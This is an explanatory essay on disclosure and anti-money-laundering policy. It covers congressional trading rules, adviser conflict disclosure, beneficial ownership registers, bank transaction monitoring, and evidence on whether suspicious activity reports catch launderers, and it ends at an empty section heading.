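An average over all 535 members of Congress can hide a few who do very well. In *Captain Gains on Capitol Hill* (2025), Wei and Zhou matched members who later became party leaders with similar members who never did. The two groups had similar returns until the promotions. Afterwards the leaders, who filed public reports like other members, beat their counterparts by up to 47 percentage points a year, and did better when their party controlled the chamber. The group of leaders is small, so a few lucky trades could account for much of that gap. Talent doesn't easily explain the timing, because members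 should have had it before the promotion too.

The STOCK Act gives members of Congress little reason to fear reporting a trade late. The usual penalty is $200, and by early 2023 Business Insider had counted 78 members who had broken the reporting rules. A member who wants to keep a profitable trade out of the papers for a few more weeks can pay the fee. The public also has trouble using the reports. In 2013 Congress dropped a requirement to put the reports of thousands of senior officials and congressional staff online, and postponed a searchable database. Voters who find a suspicious trade can act on it only at the next election, when they have to weigh it against every other reason to vote for or against the member.

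These weaknesses explain why the debate has moved from disclosure to prohibition. In January 2026 the House Administration Committee approved the Stop Insider Trading Act, which would bar members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying shares in individual companies. They could keep shares they already own and sell them after at least seven days' public notice. A rival bipartisan bill, the Restore Trust in Congress Act, would make them sell those shares. Because the notice comes before the trade, it can reduce the profit from inside knowledge. For example, if a committee chair announces a sale of defense shares, the price can fall before the chair sells.

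### Advisers who admit a conflict

Doctors, brokers and analysts often have to tell clients when they are paid to recommend a product. This is meant to make clients discount the advice, and advisers, knowing this, behave better. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea in an experiment with jars of coins.

One group of students, the estimators, guessed how much money each jar held and earned more for closer guesses. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars up close, and sent each estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters told only half of the estimators in the second group how their advisers were paid.

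| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14.20 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | about $20.20 | about $16.80 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24.20 | about $18.10 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily, guessing about $6 below it instead of $3.40, but the extra discount of $2.70 did not make up for the extra exaggeration. Their guesses ended up about $1.30 higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel justified in misleading a client who has been warned.

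The participants were students playing for small sums, with no clients to lose. Later experiments were closer to working life. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let the person receiving advice pay to punish the adviser, and found that disclosure combined with punishment reduced the bias. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers turn down the conflicted payment. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it, and they gave better advice. So the perverse effect seems to occur only when the adviser can't escape the conflict and the client can't do anything about it. A broker whose employer sets the commission is in roughly that situation, but a doctor who can decline a drug company's speaking fee is not.

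Field evidence from India suggests that disclosure rules can also shift sales toward products they don't cover. In 2010 the insurance regulator there made agents disclose their commissions on one type of policy, which combined insurance with an investment fund. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained people posing as customers to ask agents for advice. After the rule took effect, agents recommended that type of policy less often and steered customers to others that paid high commissions and had no disclosure requirement. A rule covering every policy would have prevented this shift, though it might also have produced the exaggeration that Cain and colleagues saw.

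### Who owns the company

All these duties assume that the public knows whose interests it is looking at, but a company can hide its owner. A trafficker, for example, can pay an agent to set up a limited liability company that buys a flat, so the property records show the company's name instead of his. The company's file may name only a manager he has hired, or a parent company abroad whose file names another company. An investigator has to request each file in turn, sometimes from a country that answers slowly or not at all.

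FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) observed that few American states ask who ultimately owns a company. Most do require some report, but the officers or managers it names may not be the people who own or control the business, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026) from GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress.

Congress tried to fill the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Companies had to tell FinCEN the name, date of birth, address and identity document number of each beneficial owner, meaning a real person who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. Without the control test, a company owned equally by five people would have no beneficial owner to report. Twenty-three kinds of organisation were exempt, mostly because regulators already knew about them. Unlike company accounts,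 the database was closed to journalists and business partners. Law enforcement agencies could search it, and banks could with the company's consent. The Act therefore relied on officials to read the reports, without the outside readers that disclosure duties depend on.

FinCEN opened the database in January 2024. Courts suspended the filing deadlines late that year and in early 2025, and in March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American citizens and companies. An interim rule exempted them that month, and a final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they can leave out any American owners. GAO estimated that the interim rule cut the number of companies required to report from 32.5 million to about 124,000. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for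 U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) cites a FinCEN figure of about 28,000, taken from a court complaint. By March 2026, foreign companies had filed roughly 15,000 of the 16.4 million reports in the database. Even a foreign company can avoid the duty by forming an American subsidiary and moving its American business there, as Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* explains.

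Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the case for the exemption in the U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), describing the duty as a burden on millions of law-abiding owners and saying that ending it would not compromise national security. Even a hairdresser with a one-person company had to file, and NFIB, a small-business lobby, pointed to fines of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. Many people who commented on the interim rule also feared leaks, and FinCEN cited privacy and information security when it decided to delete Americans' data. Another argument is that the reports were of limited use because FinCEN did not check them, so a trafficker could name a cousin as the owner while honest firms did the paperwork. Banks must still ask company customers who owns them when they open an account, which leaves investigators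 another way to find owners.

Opponents reply that shell companies still appear in criminal cases. GAO cites the Treasury's own 2026 risk assessment, which describes their use in laundering the proceeds of drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. In May 2026 GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to address the gap in its information, and the Treasury disagreed. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, reports that police groups, including a national association of narcotics officers, objected to the interim rule. As for the cousin, filing a false report is an offence, as structuring is, but that has no effect if nobody examines the report.

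Few people used the U.S. ownership database. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) describes a pilot program in which six federal agencies searched it. Their searches rose until September 2024, dropped the next month and generally stayed low until March 2026, and three of the agencies left the pilot. FinCEN blamed the lawsuits, changes to the program and its own interim rule. These can explain why searches stayed low, but the drop came two months before a court first paused the filing deadlines. The low use is weak evidence against ownership registers in general, since the database was new, far from complete and open to only a few offices. The United States gave up its register before anyone could learn how it would affect crime.

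The legal dispute is over how broad an exemption can be. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, the Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if reports from it "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to law enforcement. In October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that an exemption for nearly every company rewrites the law. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they also asked the court to stop the deletion of about 15 million reports, and it was unclear whether FinCEN had already started. Of these changes, the deletion would be the hardest for a later government to undo. A House committee voted 26 to 25 in 2026 to write the exemption into law,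 according to the Journal of Accountancy's *House panel backs repeal of BOI reporting by domestic companies*.

On 1 December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force published its evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, quotes its main findings. The assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable" and rated it high or substantial on nine of eleven outcomes, including financial intelligence and asset recovery. They rated it low on the transparency of company ownership and asked the United States to remove the exemption for American owners. They found that the authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but not systematically, because information is scattered and access is slow. The country has three years to act and must report its progress. It is under "enhanced follow-up", which is milder than the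 task force's grey list of countries under increased monitoring.

The task force also rated the United States low for effectiveness on ownership in 2016, when there was no register. The newer rating came a year after the exemption had freed American companies from reporting to the register, so neither rating measured what a complete register could do. In March 2024, with the register newly open, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's grade for its written rules on companies from non-compliant to largely compliant, but by 2026 that grade had fallen to partially compliant.

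### Open registers in Europe

The European Union went further than Congress with a 2018 directive that required every member state to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of companies. In 2021, the newspaper Le Monde and its partners used this access to copy Luxembourg's register and search it for politicians, criminals and tax avoiders.

A Luxembourg company and the owner of several others challenged public access to company ownership registers in court. The owner argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the general right of access, holding that it seriously interfered with privacy and the protection of personal data and that the EU had not shown it to be strictly necessary. The Court considered fighting money laundering mainly a job for public authorities and banks, but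 accepted that the press and campaign groups had a legitimate interest in the data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

A 2024 directive turned the Court's exception into a rule, and gave member states until July 2026 to apply it. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups who work on money laundering can search the registers, and the authorities must presume that their interest is legitimate. This keeps access for the people most likely to act on the information. But a supplier checking a new customer may not qualify, and a reporter who has to apply for access can't browse thousands of companies looking for something odd, as reporters did in the Luxembourg investigation.

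Britain, outside the EU, kept its register open to everyone. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness downloaded the whole register and found about 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old. Officials had not noticed, or at least had not acted, because the registry then had little power to question what companies filed. Public access let outsiders find the errors but not correct them. Since November 2025 the registry has been phasing in identity checks on directors and owners, which should remove such entries, but an adult who lends a real name and passport to someone else will still pass.

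Direct evidence on whether ownership reports change behavior is thin, and the best of it comes from American housing. In 2016 FinCEN began ordering title insurers in Manhattan and Miami to report the owners of companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage, and it later extended the orders to other cities. Hundtofte and Rantala, in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018), estimated that such purchases fell by about 70%. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022), found no detectable effect on these purchases and suggested that FinCEN had done too little to check the reports or punish false ones. If they are right, buyers had no reason to change their plans, because being named in a report that no one checked did not put them at risk.

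## How do banks monitor transactions and decide what to report?

Banks have a harder task than title insurers, which FinCEN's housing orders asked only to pass on a name. The law requires banks to examine their customers' payments and decide which ones look criminal. Suppose a small company in Ohio that imports floor tiles receives $48,000 from a firm unknown to its bank, then sends $47,500 to Hong Kong the same day. The company may be paying for tiles or moving drug money, and the bank cannot tell which.

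### Before the payment

The bank began collecting evidence when the company opened its account. It had to identify the company, anyone who owned at least 25% of it, and one person who controlled it. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes three changes to these checks that FinCEN proposed in November 2026. Banks would no longer have to identify the owners again each time an existing customer opens another account. FinCEN had already granted this relief as an exception. If the tile importer changed hands and then opened a second account, the new account alone would no longer prompt the bank to ask who owns the company. The rule would also specify what a bank must learn about each owner and state that a bank may ask for more. One change concerns owners' immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions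 to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The bank also asks what the account is for and builds a risk profile from the answers. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, describes how banks group customers by occupation, type of business or size of payments, then divide each group by risk. A $48,000 transfer that is routine for a wholesaler would be unusual for a student. Riskier customers get lower thresholds, so smaller payments trigger an alert. The supervisor found that poor grouping produced more false positives and could leave serious risks unmonitored.

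Software then checks the payments against rules. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, distinguishes two approaches. Most systems look for patterns that investigators associate with crime, such as money that arrives and leaves within a day. Some also compare customers with their own past behavior. Redhead thinks this comparison is easier, because a bank knows its customers' habits but sees only a fragment of most criminal schemes.

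Many banks set thresholds statistically. If the importer's incoming payments average $12,000 with a standard deviation of $9,000, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is $39,000, and the payment of $48,000 triggers an alert. Banks test thresholds by examining payments just above and below them. If alerts just above $39,000 never uncover suspicious activity, the threshold may be too low. If a sample of payments just below it includes suspicious ones, the threshold is too high.

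None of this works unless the software receives the payment data. HKMA found that a few banks had lost track of critical data while changing their core systems, which could leave long gaps in monitoring. In a later review, it independently rebuilt banks' rules, compared the alerts with the banks' own, and found that most rules worked as intended.

### After the alert

An analyst now looks at the importer's history, searches for the paying firm and perhaps asks for an invoice. According to Redhead, the analyst then usually discards the alert, refers the customer to the team that checks customers' backgrounds, or files a suspicious transaction report. An American bank must generally report when the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime. For money services businesses, such as shops that cash checks and send money abroad, the minimum is $2,000.

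The bank has 30 days to file a report after detecting the facts that justify it, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. If the activity continues, the bank can report again after each further 90 days. The October 2025 guidance also confirmed that a bank need not write down why it decided against reporting, although FinCEN had earlier encouraged this. Leaving out the explanation saves analysts time, but a supervisor who later asks why the bank cleared the importer may find no answer on file.

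The report goes to FinCEN, which stores it and makes it available to law enforcement. American law does not generally require the bank to stop the payment, so the money may reach Hong Kong weeks before the report reaches FinCEN. An EU bank, by contrast, must report promptly, whatever the amount, and must generally hold a suspicious payment until it has reported it. The EU has no general equivalent of the American cash report, though some members, such as Poland, have their own. An EU regulation due to apply from July 2027 will bar businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services.

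### What the customer may hear

Both systems forbid the bank to tell customers that it has reported them. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking agencies in September, explains that disclosure could alert suspects, make banks less willing to report and endanger the people who file reports.

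Banks had asked the agencies what they could still say, because many had trouble explaining frozen payments and closed accounts to customers. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the facts behind it. The Ohio bank may therefore discuss the $48,000 with the importer, ask where it came from, and explain that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It may not say that it has filed a report. The agencies do not count it as a breach if a sensible customer works out from the facts that a report was filed.

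A bank's question may let an honest importer clear up the matter with one invoice, but it also warns a guilty one, who can then prepare a false invoice or empty the account. The statement changed no rules, so banks could have asked such questions before, but those that stayed silent out of caution now have less reason to do so.

### Cash reports and structuring

Banks must file the $10,000 cash report, formally a currency transaction report, even when they suspect nothing. A 1972 Treasury rule introduced the report, and banks normally have 15 days to file it. The form is five pages long and requires the customer's address, occupation, Social Security number and identity document, among other things, according to the Southern District of California's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2025). The threshold has stayed at $10,000 while prices have risen roughly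 eightfold, so it is now equivalent to about $1,250 in 1972 dollars.

A person with $50,000 in cash can avoid the form by depositing $10,000 on each of five days. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime because people could otherwise easily avoid the reports. This applies even if the money came from a lawful source, but prosecutors must prove that the person knew about the reporting duty and split the cash to avoid it.

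U.S. prosecutors once had to prove that a person who split up cash transactions to avoid a report knew that doing so was illegal. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a casino in Reno with $100,000 in cash to pay part of a gambling debt. When the casino told him that it would have to report the payment, he went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew this was illegal. Congress removed the requirement the same year.

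Structuring deposits to avoid a routine cash report may also lead the bank to report the customer for a suspected crime. Monitoring software looks for repeated deposits just below $10,000, and RegReport's *FinCEN, financial institution regulators add answers to SAR frequently asked questions* (2025) notes that the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports covers transactions meant to evade the cash report.

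The pattern has innocent explanations too. In 2013 the IRS seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly made deposits below $10,000. Nobody charged her with a crime, and the IRS eventually returned the money. In 2019 Congress barred the agency from such seizures unless the money came from an illegal source or the deposits were split to hide another crime.

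### What happens when the threshold falls

Lowering the threshold makes it more work to avoid reports by splitting up cash. Moving $50,000 without a cash report takes five transactions when only amounts above $10,000 are reported, but 51 if reports start at $1,000. However, a lower threshold also leads to reports on many more lawful customers, and people can avoid it by going elsewhere if it applies only in some places.

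In 1988 Congress let the Treasury order lower reporting thresholds in particular areas, because launderers were already keeping transactions below $10,000. The Treasury planned to send these orders privately to the businesses concerned because, it explained in 1989, once criminals learned where the stricter rules applied, they "merely will move on to another non-targeted branch", according to the Ninth Circuit in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026).

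In March 2025 FinCEN issued and published such an order for money services businesses near the Mexican border. Shops in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas had to report every cash transaction above $200, while banks and shops in neighboring ZIP codes did not. Novedades y Servicios, a San Diego shop that cashes checks and transfers money, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. Under the order, at least 99% of its transactions needed a report. The owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the forms would take 14 to 17 hours a day. In the week the order was in force, she lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained it to. Some planned to use shops outside the area, and a similar one was a five-minute drive away.

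These are the owner's estimates from one week, made for a lawsuit. Many of her customers were people on low incomes cashing their pay, so their departure is not evidence that launderers moved. But it shows how easily customers could move, and launderers have a stronger motive to do so than people who find a form intrusive.

A district court blocked the order in southern California. In July 2026 the appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. It held that FinCEN had probably made a general rule without consulting the public or considering the cost. Judge Kenneth Lee, dissenting, thought the shop had not shown that the cost threatened its survival, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction against FinCEN's border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026).

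FinCEN had already raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025. The latest order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), applies until 1 March 2027 to cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico. It no longer covers California or Arizona, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The average transaction at Novedades was $300 to $450, so most customers of such shops fall below the higher threshold. The higher threshold also lets a launderer move up to $999 at a time without triggering a report. FinCEN encourages shops to report people who do this, but identifying them requires the judgment that a fixed threshold was meant to avoid. The order still publicly lists every ZIP code it covers.

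Financial institutions must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass information about the sender to the next institution in the chain. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. They withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026, citing the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would push people who send money to relatives toward channels with less oversight. The plan would have been milder than the border order, because institutions would have kept records for investigators to request without sending any reports to FinCEN. But it would have applied across the whole country, so customers could not have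 avoided it by going to a nearby shop that the rule didn't cover.

### Why most alerts are false

The importer's payment was one of millions, and nearly all of the others were lawful. Suppose a bank processes 10 million transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit, and its system catches 80% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The system would raise 800 true alerts and 49,995 false ones, so about 1.6% of its alerts would be true. An analyst who handles 20 alerts a day would see a true one about every three days.

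The general formula makes the cause clearer. Let b be the share of all transactions that are illicit (the base rate), s the share of those that the system catches, and f the share of lawful transactions that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alerts that are true = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is 0.0001, so there are 9,999 lawful transactions for each illicit one, and most alerts are false even when s is large and f is tiny. If 10,000 of the transactions were illicit instead of 1,000, about 14% of the same system's alerts would be correct. A bank can't observe b, because it never learns about the crimes it missed.

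The table shows several ways to improve the share, all with invented figures.

| Change | Alerts to review | Illicit caught | Illicit missed | Share of alerts true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,795 | 800 | 200 | 1.6% |
| Catch every illicit transaction, same false alerts | 50,995 | 1,000 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Stricter rules: catch 60%, wrongly flag 0.25% | 25,598 | 600 | 400 | 2.3% |
| Much stricter rules: catch 40%, wrongly flag 0.05% | 5,400 | 400 | 600 | 7.4% |
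| Monitor only the riskiest tenth of transactions, containing 600 illicit ones | 5,477 | 480 | 520 | 8.8% |

Catching every criminal would barely change the share of alerts that are correct, because the false alerts would remain. Stricter rules for triggering alerts raise that share and save analysts time, but more criminals go undetected. Much stricter rules remove nearly 90% of the alerts and triple the number of missed cases.

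Concentrating on risky customers raises the base rate of illicit transactions. In the example, 6 in 10,000 monitored transactions are illicit instead of 1 in 10,000, so the same rules produce a much higher share of correct alerts. But the bank misses the 400 illicit transactions among customers it has stopped watching. Criminals who know that the bank does little monitoring of, say, established dental practices have a reason to buy one.

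Redhead reports, from published material and 63 interviews in 2020, that 70% to 95% of alerts at real banks are false positives and 2% to 10% lead to a report. The share that leads to a report is higher than 1.6%, but a report is only an analyst's suspicion. If 5% of alerts became reports and one report in five concerned a real crime, 1% of alerts would concern a real crime. Defensive filing also raises the share of alerts that become reports without finding any more crime.

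### What machine learning changes

A rule usually tests a few facts at a time. A machine-learning model can weigh dozens together, including the customer's age, the time of day and the history of the other account, and learn from past cases which combinations mattered. One bank in the HKMA's review used a model to give each alert a second risk score. Analysts reviewed the high-scoring alerts first. The system closed the low-scoring ones automatically, and staff checked a sample of them.

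Suppose such a model closes 60% of the false alerts in the original example and 5% of the true ones. Analysts would have 20,758 alerts left, of which 3.7% would be true, and the bank would miss 240 illicit transactions instead of 200. The bank could use the time saved to review alerts from looser rules. If those rules caught 900 of the illicit transactions but wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones, the same model would leave 40,851 alerts, 855 of them true. The bank would then review fewer alerts than in the original example and miss 145 illicit transactions. A good model can therefore reduce both the alerts to review and the illicit transactions missed, which moving a threshold can't do.

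A bank can't easily check whether a real model is this good. In the first version of the example, the model closes about 30,000 alerts, and only 40 of them are true. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts would contain one or two true ones on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. If the model started closing 80 true alerts instead of 40, the bank might easily not notice. The Hong Kong bank tracks the percentage of alerts that its system wrongly closes, but the case study doesn't give the figure.

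The model's training data also has a weakness, because a bank rarely learns whether a report led to a conviction. Redhead found that financial intelligence units and police give little feedback. The bank can therefore most easily supply the cases its analysts chose to report as examples of suspicious conduct. A model trained on these cases learns to predict what analysts would report, including reports they filed out of caution, and has few examples of crimes they overlooked. HKMA still treats rule-based systems as essential, and says that the banks that cut false positives most successfully built their own staff's knowledge into the design.

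A bank's model can analyse only the payments that the bank handles, so a launderer who sends $48,000 through each of five banks may look like an ordinary importer at every one of them. Some Hong Kong banks have begun to map links between accounts, which can expose connected customers within a single bank. Redhead expected reforms inside individual banks to bring only gradual gains and preferred monitoring across the whole payment system, ideally run by a public body because joint schemes run by private banks face more legal obstacles. This monitoring could follow the launderer's money from one bank to the next, but it would let a single operator see almost everyone's payments.

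## Do suspicious transaction reports catch or deter money launderers?

A bank that dismisses an alert takes a small risk. If the customer turns out to be a launderer, the authorities may fine the bank for not reporting, but they don't fine it for reporting an innocent customer, and American law stops the customer from suing over the report. Banks and other firms in the United States filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, investigators followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of its reports. The rest may do no harm, or they may make the useful reports harder to find.

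### How a higher fine can make reports useless

Most later work starts from the model in Takáts (2006), *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, named after the fable of the boy whose false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. In the model, a bank handles transfers, a few of which launder money. If the bank pays for monitoring, it gets a signal about each transfer that is usually right, and then chooses whether to report the transfer. A report flags a transfer without showing how suspicious it is, because a short form can't hold everything the bank knows about a customer, and nobody can check afterwards how suspicious the transfer looked at the time. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

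Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 transfers launder money, far more than in reality, and that the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. It flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 lawful ones. If the bank reports only these 180, half of the reported transfers launder money, compared with about 1.2% of the other 820. The government does best to investigate in proportion to the odds of guilt, so suppose it gets to the truth about half of the reported transfers and 1.2% of the rest. It then catches 45 launderers. If the bank reports nothing or everything, the government has to treat all transfers alike. It still gets to the truth about 100 transfers but catches only 10 launderers.

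How much the bank monitors and reports depends on the size of the fine. Suppose monitoring costs $10 per transfer and each report costs $100 in staff time. Monitoring all the transfers and filing 180 reports costs $28,000 and spares the bank about 1.1 fines on average, so it pays only if the fine is above roughly $25,500. A transfer that looks clean has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being laundering that the government discovers. Once the fine passes $672,400, the expected fine for not reporting such a transfer exceeds the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transfer.

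| Fine for each missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low, such as $300 | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| $25,500 to $672,400 | Reports flagged transfers | 180 | 45 |
| Above $672,400 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10 |

Between the first two rows, neither the bank nor the government settles on one strategy. When the bank files no reports, the government checks more transfers itself, which makes monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Once the bank monitors, the government stops checking most unreported transfers, and monitoring is no longer worthwhile.

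The last row is worse than the first because the government catches the same 10 launderers, but the bank has spent $110,000 on monitoring and paperwork. This objection to very high penalties differs from those that apply to punishing criminals. The bank in this model is an honest informant, so a harsher fine only changes what it tells the government and doesn't deter a crime.

Takáts derived three remedies. The first is to lower fines until they fall within the useful range, and the second is for supervisors to promise a period without fines to banks that report well. The third and most unusual is to charge the bank a fee for each report, because every report takes attention away from the others and the bank doesn't bear the consequences. The fee matters most where filing is cheap. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, the bank would report everything once the fine passed about $6,700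 but would monitor only if it exceeded about $9,300, so no fine would work. A fee of $99 would restore the useful range, and the government could return the money to the industry.

The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a bank that stays silent is more likely to be found out. If the harm rose by half, the upper limit in the example would drop from $672,400 to about $448,000, and a $500,000 fine that had worked before would lead to excessive reporting.

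American figures from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But this evidence covers one country over a few years, and prosecutors' other priorities after the attacks of September 2001 could also explain the decline.

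The weakest assumption is that a report conveys only that the bank is suspicious. Real reports also contain names, account numbers and a written account of the bank's reasons. A detective who already has a suspect can search the database by name, however many useless reports it holds about other people. Defensive filing instead hinders analysts who read reports to find new suspects.

### Reports and convictions in Europe

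If reports catch launderers, countries where banks file more of them should convict more people. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2026) tested this in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, which looked at the 28 countries then in the European Union. They took report counts for each country from 2006 to 2014 from Europol, the EU's police agency, and convictions up to 2016 from a European collection of crime statistics. The results cover only 23 countries because the other five, including France, had no conviction figures. Reports per person grew by almost 240% on average over the period.

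They fitted the equation

convictions = A × reports^β

where both are per 100,000 people and A stands for how good a country is at turning reports into convictions. If β is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions. If it is below 1, each extra report adds less than the last.

In the simplest version, with convictions averaged over the three years after the reports, β was 0.48, so a country with twice as many reports as another had about 40% more convictions. That comparison mixes countries with different laws, and some count as reports what others would call routine notifications. When Jensen and colleagues gave each country its own A, to compare each country only with itself in other years, β rose to 0.76.

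The link disappeared when the researchers also allowed for a general rise over time. β fell to 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and was close to zero with further controls. Reports and convictions had both been rising across Europe, but convictions did not grow noticeably faster in the countries where reports grew fastest. The researchers suspect that political pressure drove both increases by making banks more anxious to file reports and prosecutors more willing to take up laundering cases.

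This is good evidence against a strong effect and weaker evidence against a modest one. Given the margin of error around the 0.18 estimate, doubling the reports could be associated with anything from about 10% fewer convictions to 40% more. The control for time could also hide a real effect. If an EU rule made every country file more reports in the same year, and convictions rose everywhere as a result, the method would count that rise as part of the general trend. The data are also rough. Slovenia's count of laundering convictions for 2011 changes from zero in one edition of the crime statistics to one in the next.

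An older comparison suggests that how a country handles reports matters more than how many it gets. According to Jensen and colleagues, Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden found in 2009 that reports had risen and convictions had fallen in the United States, while the opposite had happened in the Netherlands. They attributed the difference to more cooperative relations between Dutch authorities and banks.

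Convictions are a poor measure of what reports achieve. A count of convictions gives a courier the same weight as a cartel's banker and leaves out how much money the state recovered. A report may lead to a conviction for tax evasion, which a count of laundering cases misses. Jensen and colleagues also looked at convictions for corruption, drug trafficking and fraud and found no consistent link there either, but they had no figures for tax crimes.

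Deterrence is even harder to measure. If reporting frightened launderers away from banks, there would be fewer of them to convict, so convictions could stay flat whether the system was useless or very good. Jensen and colleagues doubt that it deterred launderers very well. They argue that launderers fear prison and frozen accounts more than paperwork, and that a report that leads nowhere may never affect the customer, because banks have to keep reports secret. A large number of reports might even help launderers hide. This is persuasive about individual reports, but launderers can still know that banks file them, and can react by avoiding banks or paying someone else to take the risk.

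The price of laundering gives a rough idea of that reaction. Takáts cites estimates from the early 2000s that professional launderers kept 5% to 15% of the money. The fee works like a tax on the crime, because a drug dealer earns less from each sale even if nobody goes to prison. Launderers would charge something even without any reports, since moving cash takes work. American officials now say that Chinese laundering networks charge 1% or 2%, and sometimes nothing, because they profit from selling the dollars to people evading China's limits on taking money abroad. If that is right, the tax has fallen sharply while the number of reports has risen.

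### What makes banks careful

Banks that report too much don't necessarily weaken deterrence. A bank that reports more doubtful cases misses fewer launderers, and most of the innocent people it reports never find out. Its reports become less accurate, but a launderer may be more likely to appear in one. Lucia Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues examined this trade-off between accuracy and deterrence in Italy in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (2023), and concluded that Italian bankers probably do over-report. The extra reports deter launderers only if analysts can still pick out the guilty people.

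A second Italian study, by Mario Gara and colleagues, is more encouraging. Using data from Italy's financial intelligence unit and supervisors, it found that banks filed more reports after an inspection of their controls against money laundering, and that the increase was not confined to poor reports. In the model, raising the fine eventually produces only worse reports, so either Italian banks had not reached that point or an inspection works differently from a fine. The second explanation is plausible, because an inspector can examine how a bank reached its decisions and criticise a lazy report as well as a missing one, while the model's fines punish only a failure to report. Italian banks could still be over-reporting, since the study measured how inspections changed reporting, not whether there was already too much of it.

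The crying-wolf model assumes that the bank is honest and weighs only its costs. Janet Gao and colleagues found that pressure on profits makes American banks laxer about money laundering. That makes sense if suspicious customers are profitable. A company that moves large sums every day and never argues about fees is worth more to a branch that is missing its targets, so staff there may interpret an alert generously without being bribed. A bank with this incentive needs a higher fine than an honest one to stay careful, which runs counter to Takáts's advice.

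### What the system recovers

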